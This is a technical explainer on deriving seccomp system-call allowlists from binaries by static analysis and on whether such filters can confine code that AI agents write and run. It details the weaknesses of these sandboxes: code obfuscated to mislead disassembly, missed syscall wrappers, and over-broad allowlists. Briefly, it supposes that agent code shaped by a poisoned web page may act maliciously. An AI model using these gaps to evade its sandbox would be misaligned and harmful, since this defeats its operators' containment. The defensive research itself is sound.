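# Deriving system call allowlists by static analysis for sandboxes that run AI-generated code

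## System calls, seccomp filters and the code that agents run

A derived system call allowlist is a list of the requests that a program may make to the operating system kernel, which refuses all others. An analysis tool works out the list from the program's machine code. This appeals to anyone who runs other people's software, because writing such a list by hand takes expert knowledge of each program. The method may also be useful for AI agents (AI models that act through tools). An agent writes code and runs it at once, and there is no developer to ask which requests the code should be allowed to make when someone wants to confine it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

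The method relies on static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The analysis is meant to find every system call the program could make, but it also includes some that the program never will. The method's value for an agent's sandbox depends on how many extra calls it allows and what an agent could do with them. Researchers built the tools for conventional software and tested them on programs such as the Nginx web server, the Redis database and several hundred Debian binaries, so any conclusion about agent-written programs is an inference from those results.

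### System calls

To open a file, send a packet or start another program, a Linux program must ask the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. Each request is a system call, which the Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel".

Every system call has a number. On x86-64, the 64-bit architecture of most PCs and servers, 0 is `read`, 1 is `write`, 59 is `execve` (run another program) and 102 is `getuid` (report the user's identity), according to Chromium's *Linux System Call Table*. *sysfilter* (DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues, 2020) counted 347 system calls in Linux 5.5. Kernel developers keep adding more. In the Linux kernel stable tree, the change log for *syscall_64.tbl*, the file that assigns the numbers, has a November 2025 entry for a new call named `listns`.

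To make a call, the program puts the number into `%rax`, one of the processor's registers (small storage slots inside the chip). It puts up to six arguments into `%rdi`, `%rsi`, `%rdx`, `%r10`, `%r8` and `%r9`, the order that the manual page *syscall(2)* gives for x86-64, and executes an instruction that is itself named `syscall`. The processor switches into kernel mode, the kernel runs the routine for that number, and the result comes back in `%rax`. Printing the word "hello" takes five instructions:

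```
mov  $1, %eax          # system call number 1: write
mov  $1, %edi          # first argument: 1, the standard output
lea  msg(%rip), %rsi   # second argument: address of the text
mov  $5, %edx          # third argument: length in bytes
syscall
```

The first line writes to `%eax`, the lower half of `%rax`, which also clears the upper half. An analysis tool can identify the call this fragment makes from the constant in that line alone. Identifying the call is harder when the constant is in a different function from the `syscall` instruction.

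Few programmers write such instructions themselves. They call a function in the C library (glibc on most Linux systems), which makes the system call for them, and the function and the system call don't always have the same name. According to the manual page *seccomp(2)*, glibc's `exit()` makes the system call `exit_group`, its `fork()` makes `clone`, and its `open()` switched from `open` to `openat` in version 2.26. Somebody who lists system calls by the function names in the source code will therefore get the list wrong, which is one argument for working from the binary, the compiled file that the processor executes.

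### Seccomp filters

By default, Linux lets a process (a running program) attempt any system call. Seccomp, short for secure computing, is a kernel feature that restricts which calls a process can make. Its original strict mode, which dates from 2005 according to rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF*, permitted four calls and killed the process on any other, so it suited little besides pure computation. Since 2012, a process has been able to give the kernel its own filter, a short program in the instruction set of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which was originally designed for filtering network packets. The kernel runs the filter on every system call before carrying it out.

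The filter's only input is a read-only record of the system call number, a code for the architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and the six raw argument values. The filter can allow the call, allow and log it, return an error to the program without executing the call, pass the decision to a supervising process, or kill the thread or the whole process.

A filter can test arguments that are plain numbers, such as the 1 for standard output in the listing above. When a program opens a file, however, the argument is a pointer, the memory address where the file name begins, and BPF cannot read what is stored there. A filter can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but it cannot tell a source file from a private key. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that this restriction prevents a known attack on older call-checking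 schemes, in which a second thread could swap the file name after the check and before the kernel used it. The filters that DeMarinis and colleagues derive check only the system call number and leave even the testable arguments unchecked.

Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) stress in *SysComb* that a process can tighten its filter but never relax it. It can add filters if the existing ones permit the necessary calls, and the kernel then runs all of them on every system call and applies the strictest result. Child processes inherit the filters, which also stay in force across `execve`, the call that replaces a process's program with another. A sandbox can therefore install a filter before the agent's code starts, and neither that code nor anything it launches can remove it. A drawback of inheritance is that a child program has to run under a list derived for its parent.

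An unprivileged process must give up the ability to gain privileges through `execve` before it can install a seccomp filter. Otherwise, an attacker could run a privileged program under a filter that reports success when the program tries to drop its privileges, even though the kernel has not dropped them.

A filter can hold a denylist, which refuses only the calls it names, or an allowlist, which permits only the calls it names. The *seccomp(2)* manual page recommends an allowlist whenever possible, because a denylist must be updated each time the kernel gains a dangerous call. For example, a denylist written in early 2025 permits `listns`, which the kernel added later. A filter meant to suit every program must also permit whatever any of them needs, so it leaves most calls available. *B-Side* (Thévenon, Nguetchouang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Docker, the container system, blocks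 only 43 of more than 350 calls by default. Deriving a separate list for each program avoids this problem.

The Linux kernel's developers write in its documentation that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". Filtering shrinks the part of the kernel that a program can reach, but control over particular files or information flows requires other mechanisms.

### A filter with four calls

DeMarinis and colleagues print a complete filter that permits the calls 0, 1, 15 and 60. These are `read`, `write`, `rt_sigreturn` (which a program makes when it finishes handling a signal) and `exit`. The caption in their paper swaps the names of the last two; Chromium's table has them the right way round. The filter has ten instructions, which do the following:

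1. Load the architecture code from the record.
2. If it is not the code for x86-64, kill the process.
3. Load the system call number.
4. If the number lies above the ordinary x86-64 range, kill the process.
5. Compare the number with 0, 1, 15 and 60 in turn, and allow the call on a match.
6. If nothing matched, kill the process.

BPF filters cannot contain loops, so every permitted call costs a comparison of its own.

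The filter checks the architecture first because the meaning of a system call number depends on it. A 64-bit Linux kernel usually still accepts calls in the old 32-bit convention, which a program makes with the instruction `int $0x80`, and the 32-bit table assigns the numbers differently. DeMarinis and colleagues give the example of 102, which is the harmless `getuid` on x86-64 but `socketcall` in the 32-bit table. Programs use `socketcall` to access the network. If an allowlist includes 102 and the filter skips the architecture check, an attacker who has taken over the process can issue number 102 through `int $0x80` and gain network access.

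Step 4 deals with x32, a variant of x86-64 with shorter pointers. x32 calls carry the same architecture code as x86-64 calls and differ only by one extra bit in the system call number. The check is redundant for an allowlist, because the extra bit pushes the number above one billion, so it can never equal 0, 1, 15 or 60. Only denylists need the test, according to a comment in the example program of *seccomp(2)*.

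Almost no real program could run with only these four calls. A C program that ends through the library's `exit()` calls `exit_group`, which is not on the list, so the kernel would kill it when it tries to exit.

### Least privilege and the two kinds of error

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege: a program or user should hold only the privileges that the job at hand requires. Linux falls well short of this by default because the kernel offers every application calls such as `execve` and `listen`, the call for accepting network connections. DeMarinis and colleagues found that about 45% of the C and C++ applications in Debian's development distribution don't use `execve` and about 65% don't use `listen`.

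DeMarinis and colleagues expect that blocking the system calls a program does not need will give an attacker who seizes control of it fewer services to abuse and fewer kernel bugs to exploit. They assume that the program is benign but has a memory error that an outsider exploits, and they rule out programs with malicious parts. Code that an agent wrote after reading a poisoned web page may not fit that assumption. If that code opens a network connection on purpose, a correct analysis puts the connection calls on the allowlist.

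Two sets make the tools' errors easy to state. Let $G$ be the set of system calls that the program legitimately needs, over every input and condition it may meet. Let $S$ be the set that the analysis derives. Then

- the false positives are $S \setminus G$ (S minus G), the calls on the list that the program never makes;
- the false negatives are $G \setminus S$ (G minus S), the calls the program needs and the list lacks.

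Suppose a toy program that counts the words in a file has $G$ = {`openat`, `read`, `write`, `close`, `exit_group`}. The analysis finds the first four, misses `exit_group`, and adds `socket` and `connect` because a library that the program loads contains networking code. The false positives, `socket` and `connect`, don't change how the word counter runs, but they let anyone who takes it over reach the network. The false negative, `exit_group`, causes the word counter to crash.

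Tool builders treat these errors very differently. Thévenon and colleagues accept that false positives make a filter less strict, but they call a false negative "unacceptable in production" because the filter then flags normal behaviour as an attack. A missing call may belong to an error handler that runs once a year, and according to *seccomp(2)*, testing may not uncover such bugs in rarely used code. The calls a program makes can also depend on the hardware. Programs usually read the clock without a system call, through code that the kernel places in their own memory, but on some hardware that code falls back to the real call.

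For the same reason, these researchers distrust allowlists made by running the program and recording its calls. A recording contains only the calls made during the test runs, so it tends to produce false negatives. A static analysis is sound when it guarantees $G \subseteq S$, meaning no false negatives. Thévenon and colleagues concede that no existing tool for binaries, including their own, can fully guarantee this. Researchers usually can't measure $G$ exactly either, so they estimate it.

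The preference makes sense for a web server that has to stay up, but it is less obviously right for an agent's code. A false negative may make one command fail, which the agent can often rewrite or retry, whereas a false positive gives a privilege to code that nobody has read. The tools still reflect the server operator's priorities.

### What agents run

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a sandbox for agents on developers' machines, describes coding agents that run shell commands proposed by the model, scripts from package registries, build steps and third-party plugins. A single task may invoke `npm install` (a package installer), `pytest` (a test runner), `curl` (a download tool) or freshly generated Python dozens of times a minute, and no human has reviewed the code. Wang and Zheng consider ordinary harms, such as a mistaken command that deletes a directory tree, or code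 that reads a login key or contacts an attacker's server.

Static analysis depends more on the form of the code than on its purpose. If the agent writes and compiles a C program, the binary contains the agent's logic, and a tool can analyse it. If the agent writes Python, the binary that runs is the Python interpreter, which is the same file whatever the script does. Shell commands and build tools mostly start other programs, each of which needs its own set of system calls.

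Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, doubt that the usual ways of setting a policy, in which a developer writes it or an analyst infers it from the code, carry over to agents. They argue that both methods lack a basis there, because there is no developer's intent beyond the user's request and "there is no fixed program to analyze", since the agent writes programs as it runs. The least privilege for a task is known only once the user has stated the task.

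This is true of a whole session, but not always of the individual programs run in it. `curl` and a binary that the agent has just compiled are both fixed programs, so a tool can derive a list for either one before it runs, if there is time. DeMarinis and colleagues analyzed about half of Debian's C and C++ applications in under 30 seconds each, and about 90% in at most 200 seconds each. If an agent runs dozens of commands a minute, the operator would have to derive the lists for installed programs in advance and store them. The agent would still have to wait for each new binary to be analyzed before running it.

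### From binary to filter in four steps

Thévenon and colleagues divide the analysis of a binary into disassembling it, recovering its control flow, finding its `syscall` instructions, and inferring which system call numbers they can use. The steps below combine the last two and add writing the filter at the end.

1. Recover the code. The tool collects the program's binary and the shared libraries that it loads, and translates their bytes back into instructions. It has to tell code from data and find where each function begins.
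2. Find what is reachable. Starting from the points where execution can begin, the tool follows calls from function to function and builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. Some calls take their target from a register or from memory, so the target is settled only when the program runs. The tool then assumes that many functions could be the target, and functions that never run bring their system calls into the list.
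3. Resolve each call number. At every reachable `syscall` instruction, the tool works backward to the constants that `%rax` could hold. This is easy when the constant stands on the line above, as in the "hello" listing. It is hard when the instruction sits inside a wrapper, a function that receives the number as an argument and makes the call for its caller. A tool that handles wrappers badly may miss calls, or may list every call that any caller could request.
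4. Write the filter. The tool turns the resulting set $S$ into comparisons like those in the four-call example. DeMarinis and colleagues attach a small library to the program, which installs the filter while the program is loading. Where one program launches others, their tool can merge the lists into a single filter, and each program then holds the calls of all the rest.

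## Finding which code in a binary can run

Almost every Linux program loads the C library, which contains code for almost every system call. In *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications*, Canella, Werner and colleagues (2020) point out that an allowlist built from all the code present would therefore block next to nothing. Their tool, Chestnut, has to identify which functions can run, as do sysfilter (DeMarinis and colleagues) and B-Side (Thévenon and colleagues).

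### Turning bytes back into instructions

x86-64 instructions vary in length, and no marker separates them. The bytes also don't show whether they are instructions or data. *XDA* (2020), a paper on a machine-learning disassembler, explains that in the worst case the only difference between code and data is that the processor can reach code at run time. A perfect disassembler would therefore have to predict where any program's execution can go. This problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every program.

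*Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* (Engel, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that jumps over one byte of data, `2A`, and lands on a return instruction, the single byte `C3`. A disassembler that takes the data byte for code reads the two bytes together as `2A C3`, a valid instruction (`sub al, bl`) that subtracts one register from another, and misses the return. The same program stores the number 0x4003, which is also an address inside its code, so a tool may mistake the number for a pointer. Debugging information does not settle such cases, although the compiler had the information needed to settle them when it built the file.

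Sysfilter avoids the general problem by accepting only binaries that follow the conventions of GCC and LLVM, the two main compiler families on Linux. Both keep code and data in separate sections of the file, and both write stack-unwinding records that give the address range of every function. C++ programs need these records to back out of a function when an error occurs, but GCC and LLVM write them for C programs too. The records remain even in stripped binaries, which lack the table of function and variable names. Sysfilter reads the function boundaries from the records and decodes each function from its first byte to its last. This method does not work for the output of the Microsoft and Intel C++ compilers, which mix data into code.

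*Towards Optimal Use of Exception Handling Information for Function Detection* (2021) compared the function starts given in these records with the true ones in 1,352 binaries and found 34,772 false starts in 488 of them. All but three came from functions that the compiler had split into separate pieces, each with its own record. The false starts probably do little harm to sysfilter's call graph, because sysfilter also follows jumps from one function into another, which would link the pieces of a split function.

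An agent that compiles ordinary C with GCC will presumably produce binaries that these tools handle well. Code written to mislead the analysis may not follow the patterns that compilers produce, since a few lines of assembly can place data among the instructions. Thévenon and colleagues explicitly assume that the binary is not obfuscated.

Engel and colleagues prefer to have the compiler add metadata to the binary that helps disassemble it. This makes binaries 27% larger and compilation 57% slower. When they disassembled 198 test programs using this metadata and recompiled them, 197 still passed their tests. A sandbox operator could in principle require every program an agent builds to include such metadata, but would need a compiler that the agent cannot replace.

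### The direct call graph

Most calls name their target in the instruction itself, and sysfilter follows these first:

1. Put into a set the program's entry point and the functions that the loader runs at start-up and exit, both for the program and for each of its libraries.
2. Scan every function in the set for direct calls. Include jumps into other functions, because compilers often turn a call at the very end of a function into a jump.
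3. If a call leads into a library, look up the function by name, as the loader would.
4. Add each target to the set, and repeat from step 2 until a pass finds nothing new.

Let $E$ be the set of starting functions from step 1. For any set of functions $X$, let $R(X)$ be $X$ plus every function reachable from it through direct calls. The direct call graph then contains the functions in $R(E)$.

A plain search for call instructions would miss some links between functions. Glibc keeps several versions of some functions for different processors and picks one at run time, so sysfilter adds links to all of them. In glibc 2.24, about 30 functions lie entirely inside other functions, and execution runs from the outer one into the inner one without a call. Sysfilter finds these by comparing function boundaries.

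### Calls through a pointer

An indirect call takes its target from a register or memory. *SysPart* (Rajagopalan, Kleftogiorgos and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Nginx, where the sorting function `ngx_sort` receives the address of a comparison function as an argument, keeps it in the register `%r15`, and calls the function at that address. C programs use indirect calls for callbacks and tables of handlers, and C++ programs use them for virtual methods. The direct call graph has no edges from these calls to their targets.

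Finding the exact target of an indirect call is undecidable in general, because a program can store a pointer in memory under one name and read it back under another. The tools therefore rely on the weaker fact that an indirect call can reach a function only if some part of the program has taken that function's address. Let $A$ be the set of all address-taken functions. Assuming that every indirect call may go to any member of $A$ includes all real targets, and the functions that might run are then $R(E \cup A)$.

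Most Linux distributions build position-independent programs, which the loader can place anywhere in memory. Each absolute address stored in such a program has a relocation, a record the loader uses to fill in the right value. Sysfilter finds $A$ by collecting the relocations that refer to the start of a function. Without relocations, it could not reliably tell whether a value such as 0x4003 is an address or an ordinary number, so it rejects programs that are not position-independent. According to Canella and colleagues, these include many Go programs and, by default, statically linked C and C++ programs. An agent that writes in Go may well produce binaries that sysfilter cannot analyze.

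### Pruning the graph, or growing it

Counting every address-taken function is safe but wasteful. A large library takes the addresses of many functions in code that a given program never runs, and each of those functions brings in everything it calls. Sysfilter starts from this full set and prunes it:

1. Begin with $R(E \cup A)$.
2. For each function in $A$, find the places that take its address. If all of them lie in functions outside the current set, strike the function from $A$.
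3. If the binary has symbols (the names, addresses and sizes of its functions and data), do the same for tables of function pointers. When no function in the set refers to a table, its entries no longer count as taking an address.
4. Compute $R(E \cup A)$ again with the smaller $A$, and repeat until nothing more drops out.

B-Side works in the opposite direction. It starts with the code that certainly looks reachable and adds only what Thévenon and colleagues call "active addresses taken":

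1. Begin with the functions that the program can reach without any guess about indirect calls.
2. Collect every code address that an instruction in those functions loads. These are the active addresses.
3. Link each indirect call to all active addresses, which may bring new functions into the set.
4. Search the new functions for further addresses, and repeat until none turn up.

For a library, B-Side starts from the functions that the program uses, so it ignores pointers set up in unused parts of the library.

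Growing the set of reachable functions can produce a smaller result than pruning it. Suppose a signal handler reinstalls itself whenever it runs, and no other code installs it. Sysfilter starts with the handler in the set and keeps it because a function in the set, the handler itself, takes its address. B-Side starts without the handler and never adds it, because only the handler's own code loads its address. This follows from the published descriptions of the two algorithms, though neither paper includes the example.

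B-Side is also much slower, mainly because of angr, the analysis framework that builds its initial graph. Building the graph took 682 seconds for Redis and 999 seconds for HAProxy, a load balancer. B-Side did not finish analyzing 112 of 326 dynamically linked Debian programs within three hours, and graph construction accounted for 73% of its timeouts. Sysfilter's median time for one pass of graph construction was about 10 seconds.

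### Ten functions, eight or five

DeMarinis and colleagues illustrate pruning with a toy program that has a `main` function and ten others, `f1` to `f10`. The table lists one invented system call for each function, to show which privileges keeping that function adds to the allowlist.

| Function | How the program refers to it | Invented call | No pruning | Pruned, stripped binary | Pruned, with symbols |
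|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | entry point | `exit_group` | kept | kept | kept |
| `f1` | `main` calls it | `read` | kept | kept | kept |
| `f3` | `f1` returns its address, and `main` calls it through a pointer | `write` | kept | kept | kept |
| `f9` | runs automatically before `main` | `mmap` | kept | kept | kept |
| `f10` | `f9` calls it | `getrandom` | kept | kept | kept |
| `f4` | `f2` returns its address | `socket` | kept | dropped | dropped |
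| `f5` | `f4` calls it | `connect` | kept | dropped | dropped |
| `f6` | its address is in a table | `unlink` | kept | kept | dropped |
| `f7` | its address is in the same table | `clone` | kept | kept | dropped |
| `f8` | `f7` calls it | `execve` | kept | kept | dropped |
| `f2` | nothing refers to it | `ptrace` | absent | absent | absent |
| **Functions kept** | | | **10** | **8** | **5** |

Only the first five functions ever run. They allocate memory, fetch random bytes, read, write and exit. Direct calls lead from `main` and `f9` to `f1` and `f10`, four functions in total. The program also takes the addresses of `f3`, `f4`, `f6` and `f7`, and including those functions adds `f5` and `f8`. Without pruning, the allowlist therefore permits opening network connections, deleting files (`unlink`) and starting other programs (`clone` and `execve`), even though the program only reads and writes.

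The first round of pruning removes `f4`, because only `f2` takes its address and `f2` never runs. It also removes `f5`, which depended on `f4`, and this takes the network calls off the allowlist. Pruning stops there in a stripped binary, because the tool cannot determine where the table containing `f6` and `f7` begins and ends, and so cannot rule out that running code uses it. An attacker who took over this program could no longer reach the network through the two removed calls but could still launch a shell.

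With symbols, sysfilter can determine that only `f5`, which it has already removed, refers to the table. It therefore removes `f6`, `f7` and `f8` too, leaving exactly the functions that run. B-Side's procedure, applied by hand from the same starting functions, leaves the same five without needing symbols.

Compilers include symbols by default, so a program that an agent has just built should get the tighter pruning for its own code. The operator may have to install separate symbol files from the Linux distribution to get the same pruning for the libraries the program loads.

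DeMarinis and colleagues analyzed about 30,000 Debian binaries and found that the pruned graph always gave a number of system calls between those of the direct graph and the unpruned graph. This follows from how the graphs are built, because the pruned graph contains the direct graph and is contained in the unpruned one. They take this as evidence that the result is tight, but the comparison can't show how close the pruned graph's system calls are to the ones the programs need.

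### Narrowing each call

Working out the targets of individual calls also shrinks the graph. SysPart, the tool of Rajagopalan and colleagues, starts from a pruned graph like sysfilter's and traces pointer values through it. In the sorting example, it follows `%r15` back to the argument of `ngx_sort`, finds two callers that each pass one comparison function, and determines that the call has exactly two targets. It can also discard a function whose address the program uses only in a comparison. If any path leads back to a value loaded from memory, SysPart stops tracing that call. It falls back to the address-taken functions and uses an older tool, TypeArmor, to exclude those that expect more arguments than the call supplies.

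These refinements leave most of the problem unsolved. SysPart derives a list for a server's main loop, which handles requests after start-up. Nginx's list has 104 system calls, and all 104 can be reached from address-taken functions through direct calls alone. The same is true of 85 of 85 for Redis, 92 of 92 for the Apache web server, 102 of 103 for the Bind name server, 82 of 85 for the Memcached cache, and 74 of 93 for the Lighttpd web server.

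An allowlist includes every system call that reachable code can make, so resolving 99 indirect calls exactly does little to shorten the list if the hundredth might go to almost any address-taken function. For example, Nginx uses `execve` to start a new version of itself when an administrator requests an upgrade, which happens outside the main loop. But the program takes the address of the function that does this, and SysPart cannot rule out that an indirect call inside the loop reaches it, so `execve` stays on the list.

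The C library alone contains many indirect calls. In *Poster*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Ahn, Kim and colleagues counted 608 indirect call sites in glibc 2.36, compared with 103 in version 1.2.5 of musl, a smaller C library, and 76 in musl 1.1.18. They counted sites in the source code, across 4,052 files for glibc, so the number in a compiled library may differ, and a single program reaches only some of them. Building an agent's programs against musl might still reduce the guesswork, but the number of excess system calls can't be inferred from the number of call sites.

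Compiler settings also affect the allowlist. When Rajagopalan and colleagues built Memcached without optimization, SysPart listed 13 more system calls than for the optimized builds, largely because the unoptimized binary had more address-taken functions. GCC does not optimize by default, so a test program that an agent compiles without optimization flags may get a looser allowlist.

A tool that has the source code can compare function signatures, meaning the types of the arguments and result. Chestnut's compiler component lets an indirect call reach only functions whose signature matches the call. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) describes a similar check on the number and types of parameters. This helps when a program's callbacks differ in type, but it would rule out none of the toy program's address-taken functions, which all accept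 no arguments and return nothing. Chestnut's separate component for binaries has no type information and relies on angr's graph.

Points-to analysis computes which objects or functions each pointer in the program could refer to. It follows pointers through memory, which SysPart does not do. It has to consider the whole program at once and scales badly. Compiling Nginx with Chestnut's signature matching was 73 times faster than with an earlier tool that used points-to analysis. Canella and colleagues consider the two methods equally accurate, but Rajagopalan and colleagues found a difference that matters for security when they compared SysPart with TSP, a source-code tool that uses points-to analysis, on six servers. TSP blocked `execve` after start-up in four of the servers, compared with two for SysPart. SysPart also allowed 8.33% more system calls on average.

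Researchers have also tried points-to analysis on binaries, where types and variable boundaries are missing. *iResolveX* (Santra, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with one such analysis, BPA, then uses a learned model and further checks to discard unlikely targets. This cut the average number of targets per call by 44.3%, while recall, the share of true targets that remain, fell from 98.2% to 97.8%. BPA alone had already missed almost 2% of the true targets, although it is supposed to be safe.

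Scores for purely learned methods also need some caution. In *Long-Range Indirect Control-Flow Prediction in Stripped Binaries via Dual Virtual Hubs*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) retested an earlier model after removing functions that appeared in both its training and test data. The model's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of predictions that are correct, dropped from 94.6% to 90.92%. That accuracy is useful to an analyst exploring a binary, but it doesn't guarantee that an allowlist includes every system call the program needs.

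### Missing edges

If the graph lacks a link that the program uses, the function at the other end can look unreachable, and its system calls can be left off the allowlist. If a tool missed the pointer through which `main` calls `f3` in the toy program, for example, the allowlist would lack `write`, and the kernel would kill the program when it first tried to produce output. One missing link does no harm if another path leads to the same function or if other reachable code makes the same system calls, so a resolver that misses 2% of call targets does not necessarily miss 2% of the system calls.

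General-purpose tools tend to miss code that can run. Thévenon and colleagues found that angr's graph lacks many function-pointer links in most programs, so B-Side adds its own. TSP originally missed function pointers that a program passes to library functions, such as a comparison function passed to a sorting routine. Rajagopalan and colleagues fixed this and other faults before comparing the tools, because a list can look better for being short when it actually omits calls the program needs.

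B-Side's definition counts addresses that an instruction loads, so it may miss `f6` and `f7`, whose addresses are in a table that the compiler filled in advance. This is harmless in the toy program because no running code uses the table. If `main` called a function through the table, a tool that followed the definition exactly would miss the target unless angr had already resolved the call. DeMarinis and colleagues criticize an earlier study of Linux programs for leaving out such tables.

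Test results give some support to both graphs. DeMarinis and colleagues confined 411 binaries with sysfilter's lists and ran about 38,500 tests, excluding those that launch arbitrary external programs, and none failed. Thévenon and colleagues traced six applications through their full test suites and found that B-Side had identified every system call they recorded. Sysfilter had missed some, which they attribute mainly to how it reads system call numbers inside wrappers, not to its call graph.

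## Working out which system call each instruction makes

The call graph shows which `syscall` instructions a program can reach. To work out which system calls those instructions make, the tool has to find every value that `%rax` could hold at each one.

In most C and C++ programs, it is easy to work out which system call an instruction makes, because the code loads a constant into `%eax` and then executes `syscall`. DeMarinis and colleagues found only two exceptions to this pattern among the roughly 30,000 Debian binaries they analyzed. But if a single reachable instruction might make any system call, the tool has to permit them all or risk breaking the program.

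### Looking back a fixed distance

The simplest method is to read backward from the `syscall` instruction until some instruction supplies a constant. Chestnut's component for binaries does this, starting with `%rax` as the unknown. When it reaches a copy from another register, it follows that register instead. It stops after a fixed number of instructions, which Canella and colleagues set to 30 for their tests.

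They considered 30 large enough for their 18 applications, but Thévenon and colleagues ran Chestnut on several hundred Debian programs and found it too short for many programs and libraries. A glibc patch posted on Sourceware addresses the same difficulty. It would load the system call number in the instruction directly before `syscall`, because a gap between the two makes the call harder for both tools and people to identify.

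A longer search would not fix everything. Consider this fragment:

```
        mov  $0, %eax          # 0: read
        test %edx, %edx
        je   ask
        mov  $1, %eax          # 1: write
ask:    syscall
```

The program calls `read` if `%edx` is zero and `write` otherwise. A search that goes backward through the instructions in the order they are listed finds the 1, the number for `write`, stops there, and leaves `read` off the allowlist. Canella and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype does not handle a `syscall` instruction that the program can reach from several places with different system call numbers. They expect this to matter little, because compilers usually put a separate copy of the instruction wherever the program needs one.

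Chestnut has an optional second stage that runs the program, records its system calls and adds any that the static analysis missed. In Canella and colleagues' own tests, this stage added 13 calls for SQLite, 4 each for Nginx and Memcached, and 3 for Redis. They attribute all of these to edge cases that a full implementation could cover, but the paper does not separate the causes, so some may come from errors in the call graph. The recording only catches calls that the tests trigger, so the analysis may have missed others.

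### Following definitions inside a function

Sysfilter follows use-define chains, which link each instruction that reads a register to every instruction that could have written the value. In the fragment above, `syscall` reads `%rax`, and the chain leads to both `mov` instructions, so Sysfilter lists both `read` and `write`. This works however far the constants are from `syscall`, as long as they are in the same function.

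The chains break when the number passes through memory. Without optimization, GCC keeps local variables on the stack, the area of memory where functions store their working data. The same choice between two calls might then compile to:

```
        movq $0, -8(%rbp)      # 0: read
        test %edx, %edx
        je   ask
        movq $1, -8(%rbp)      # 1: write
ask:    movq -8(%rbp), %rax
        syscall
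```

Only one instruction now writes `%rax`, and it loads the value from memory. To determine that value, the tool would have to find every instruction that could have written to that address, including those that write through pointers. Sysfilter doesn't attempt this. It aborts, or warns if the user has chosen that option, because the allowlist may be incomplete.

An agent's C program rarely contains code like this if it uses ordinary library functions, because the `syscall` instructions are then in the C library, which Linux distributions compile with optimization. The problem arises when the agent writes its own `syscall` instruction and keeps the number in a variable.

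SysPart, Rajagopalan and colleagues' tool, traces `%rax` the same way it traces function pointers. It can therefore follow a system call number back to a function's callers, but it too stops at a load from memory.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution runs code with symbols in place of unknown values. If a register holds an unknown value *x* and the code adds 1, the register then holds *x* + 1. Symbolic execution also tracks values through memory, so if the code stores 1 on the stack and loads it back, the result is 1.

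Researchers used a related technique on system calls well before they derived allowlists from binaries. To restore the names of C library functions in programs that had lost them, Jacobson, Rosenblum and Miller (2011), in *Labeling Library Functions in Stripped Binaries*, built a tool that collected the instructions affecting `%eax` before each system call and evaluated them symbolically to recover the call's number. A failure there meant a missing label, but when building a filter it can break the program or result in every call being permitted.

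Running a whole program symbolically from its entry point is not feasible, because the number of possible paths multiplies with every branch. B-Side starts at the `syscall` instruction instead. It works on basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that execute from first to last without branching:

1. Step back from the block containing `syscall` to the blocks that can lead to it, nearest first.
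2. From each of these blocks, execute forward symbolically toward the `syscall` instruction, keeping to the blocks that the backward search has visited.
3. Read `%rax` on arrival. If it holds a definite number, add that number to the result and stop searching further back on this path.
4. If `%rax` is still symbolic, step back further and try again.

In the second fragment, B-Side can't determine `%rax` from the last block alone, because the value depends on what the stack holds. It finds `write` when it starts from the block that stores 1, and `read` when it starts from the first block and takes the jump. It lists both calls and doesn't search any further back.

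Executing forward also avoids a problem with purely backward search. Suppose the program loads the system call number, calls the copying function `memcpy`, and then executes `syscall`. A backward search enters `memcpy` at its end, and when it reaches the beginning, it has to consider every place in the program that calls `memcpy`. B-Side executes forward toward one particular `syscall` instruction, so it can ignore unrelated callers.

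A link missing from the graph can hide a number here too, because the search never visits the block that sets it.

The time required also varies greatly between programs. Finding the system call numbers for Nginx took 9 seconds and required symbolically executing 21 blocks. For Memcached, it took 810 seconds and 1,105 blocks, more than twice as long as building the graph. Of B-Side's timeouts on dynamically linked Debian programs, 15% occurred during this step.

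### Wrappers

A wrapper gets the number from its caller, so the constant is in a different function from the `syscall` instruction. The best-known example is glibc's `syscall()`, which programs use for system calls that have no library function of their own. A program that calls `syscall(186)` gets the system call `gettid`, which reports a thread's identity. The GNU C Library's *syscall.S* begins by moving the number into place:

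```
movq %rdi, %rax     # first argument: the system call number
movq %rsi, %rdi     # second argument becomes the first
...
syscall
```

The function contains no constant, so neither a longer backward search nor a use-define chain confined to the function can find one. The second instruction also overwrites `%rdi`, so at the `syscall` instruction that register holds an argument of the system call, not its number. A tool has to look at the value of `%rdi` when the function starts.

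musl, the smaller C library, has had more than one wrapper. In musl's *syscall.s*, from an early version, the function `__syscall` takes the number in `%rdi`, as glibc's does. The musl source file *syscall_cp.s* defines another, `__syscall_cp_asm`, for calls during which one thread may cancel another. Its first argument is the address of a flag that shows whether a cancellation is pending, and the number comes second, in `%rsi`. A tool that expects the number in the first argument would therefore follow the address of the flag.

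glibc now has a similar function. In version 2.42, the GNU C Library's *syscall_cancel.S* defines `__syscall_cancel_arch`, which also takes the flag's address in `%rdi` and the number in `%rsi`. Calls that may wait for a long time, such as `read` and `connect`, are typical points at which a thread can be cancelled, so this wrapper probably matters to a great many programs. Sysfilter has a special rule for `syscall()`, but DeMarinis and colleagues describe none for other wrappers. An operator who wants to use it with a recent glibc should check this before relying on the lists.

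Go programs usually make system calls through Go's own runtime. Thévenon and colleagues report that Go's wrappers receive their arguments on the stack, which defeats tools that follow only registers. According to Ecosyste.ms' *go2seccomp* page, an early version of go2seccomp, a filter generator for Go programs, avoided this problem by looking for calls to Go's `syscall` package. It missed all calls made any other way. The current version examines the `SYSCALL` instructions themselves, so it should also find calls from C code built into a static Go program.

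Rust's standard library mostly relies on the C library, so a Rust program can use the same system call wrappers as a C program. Rust code can also define its own wrappers.

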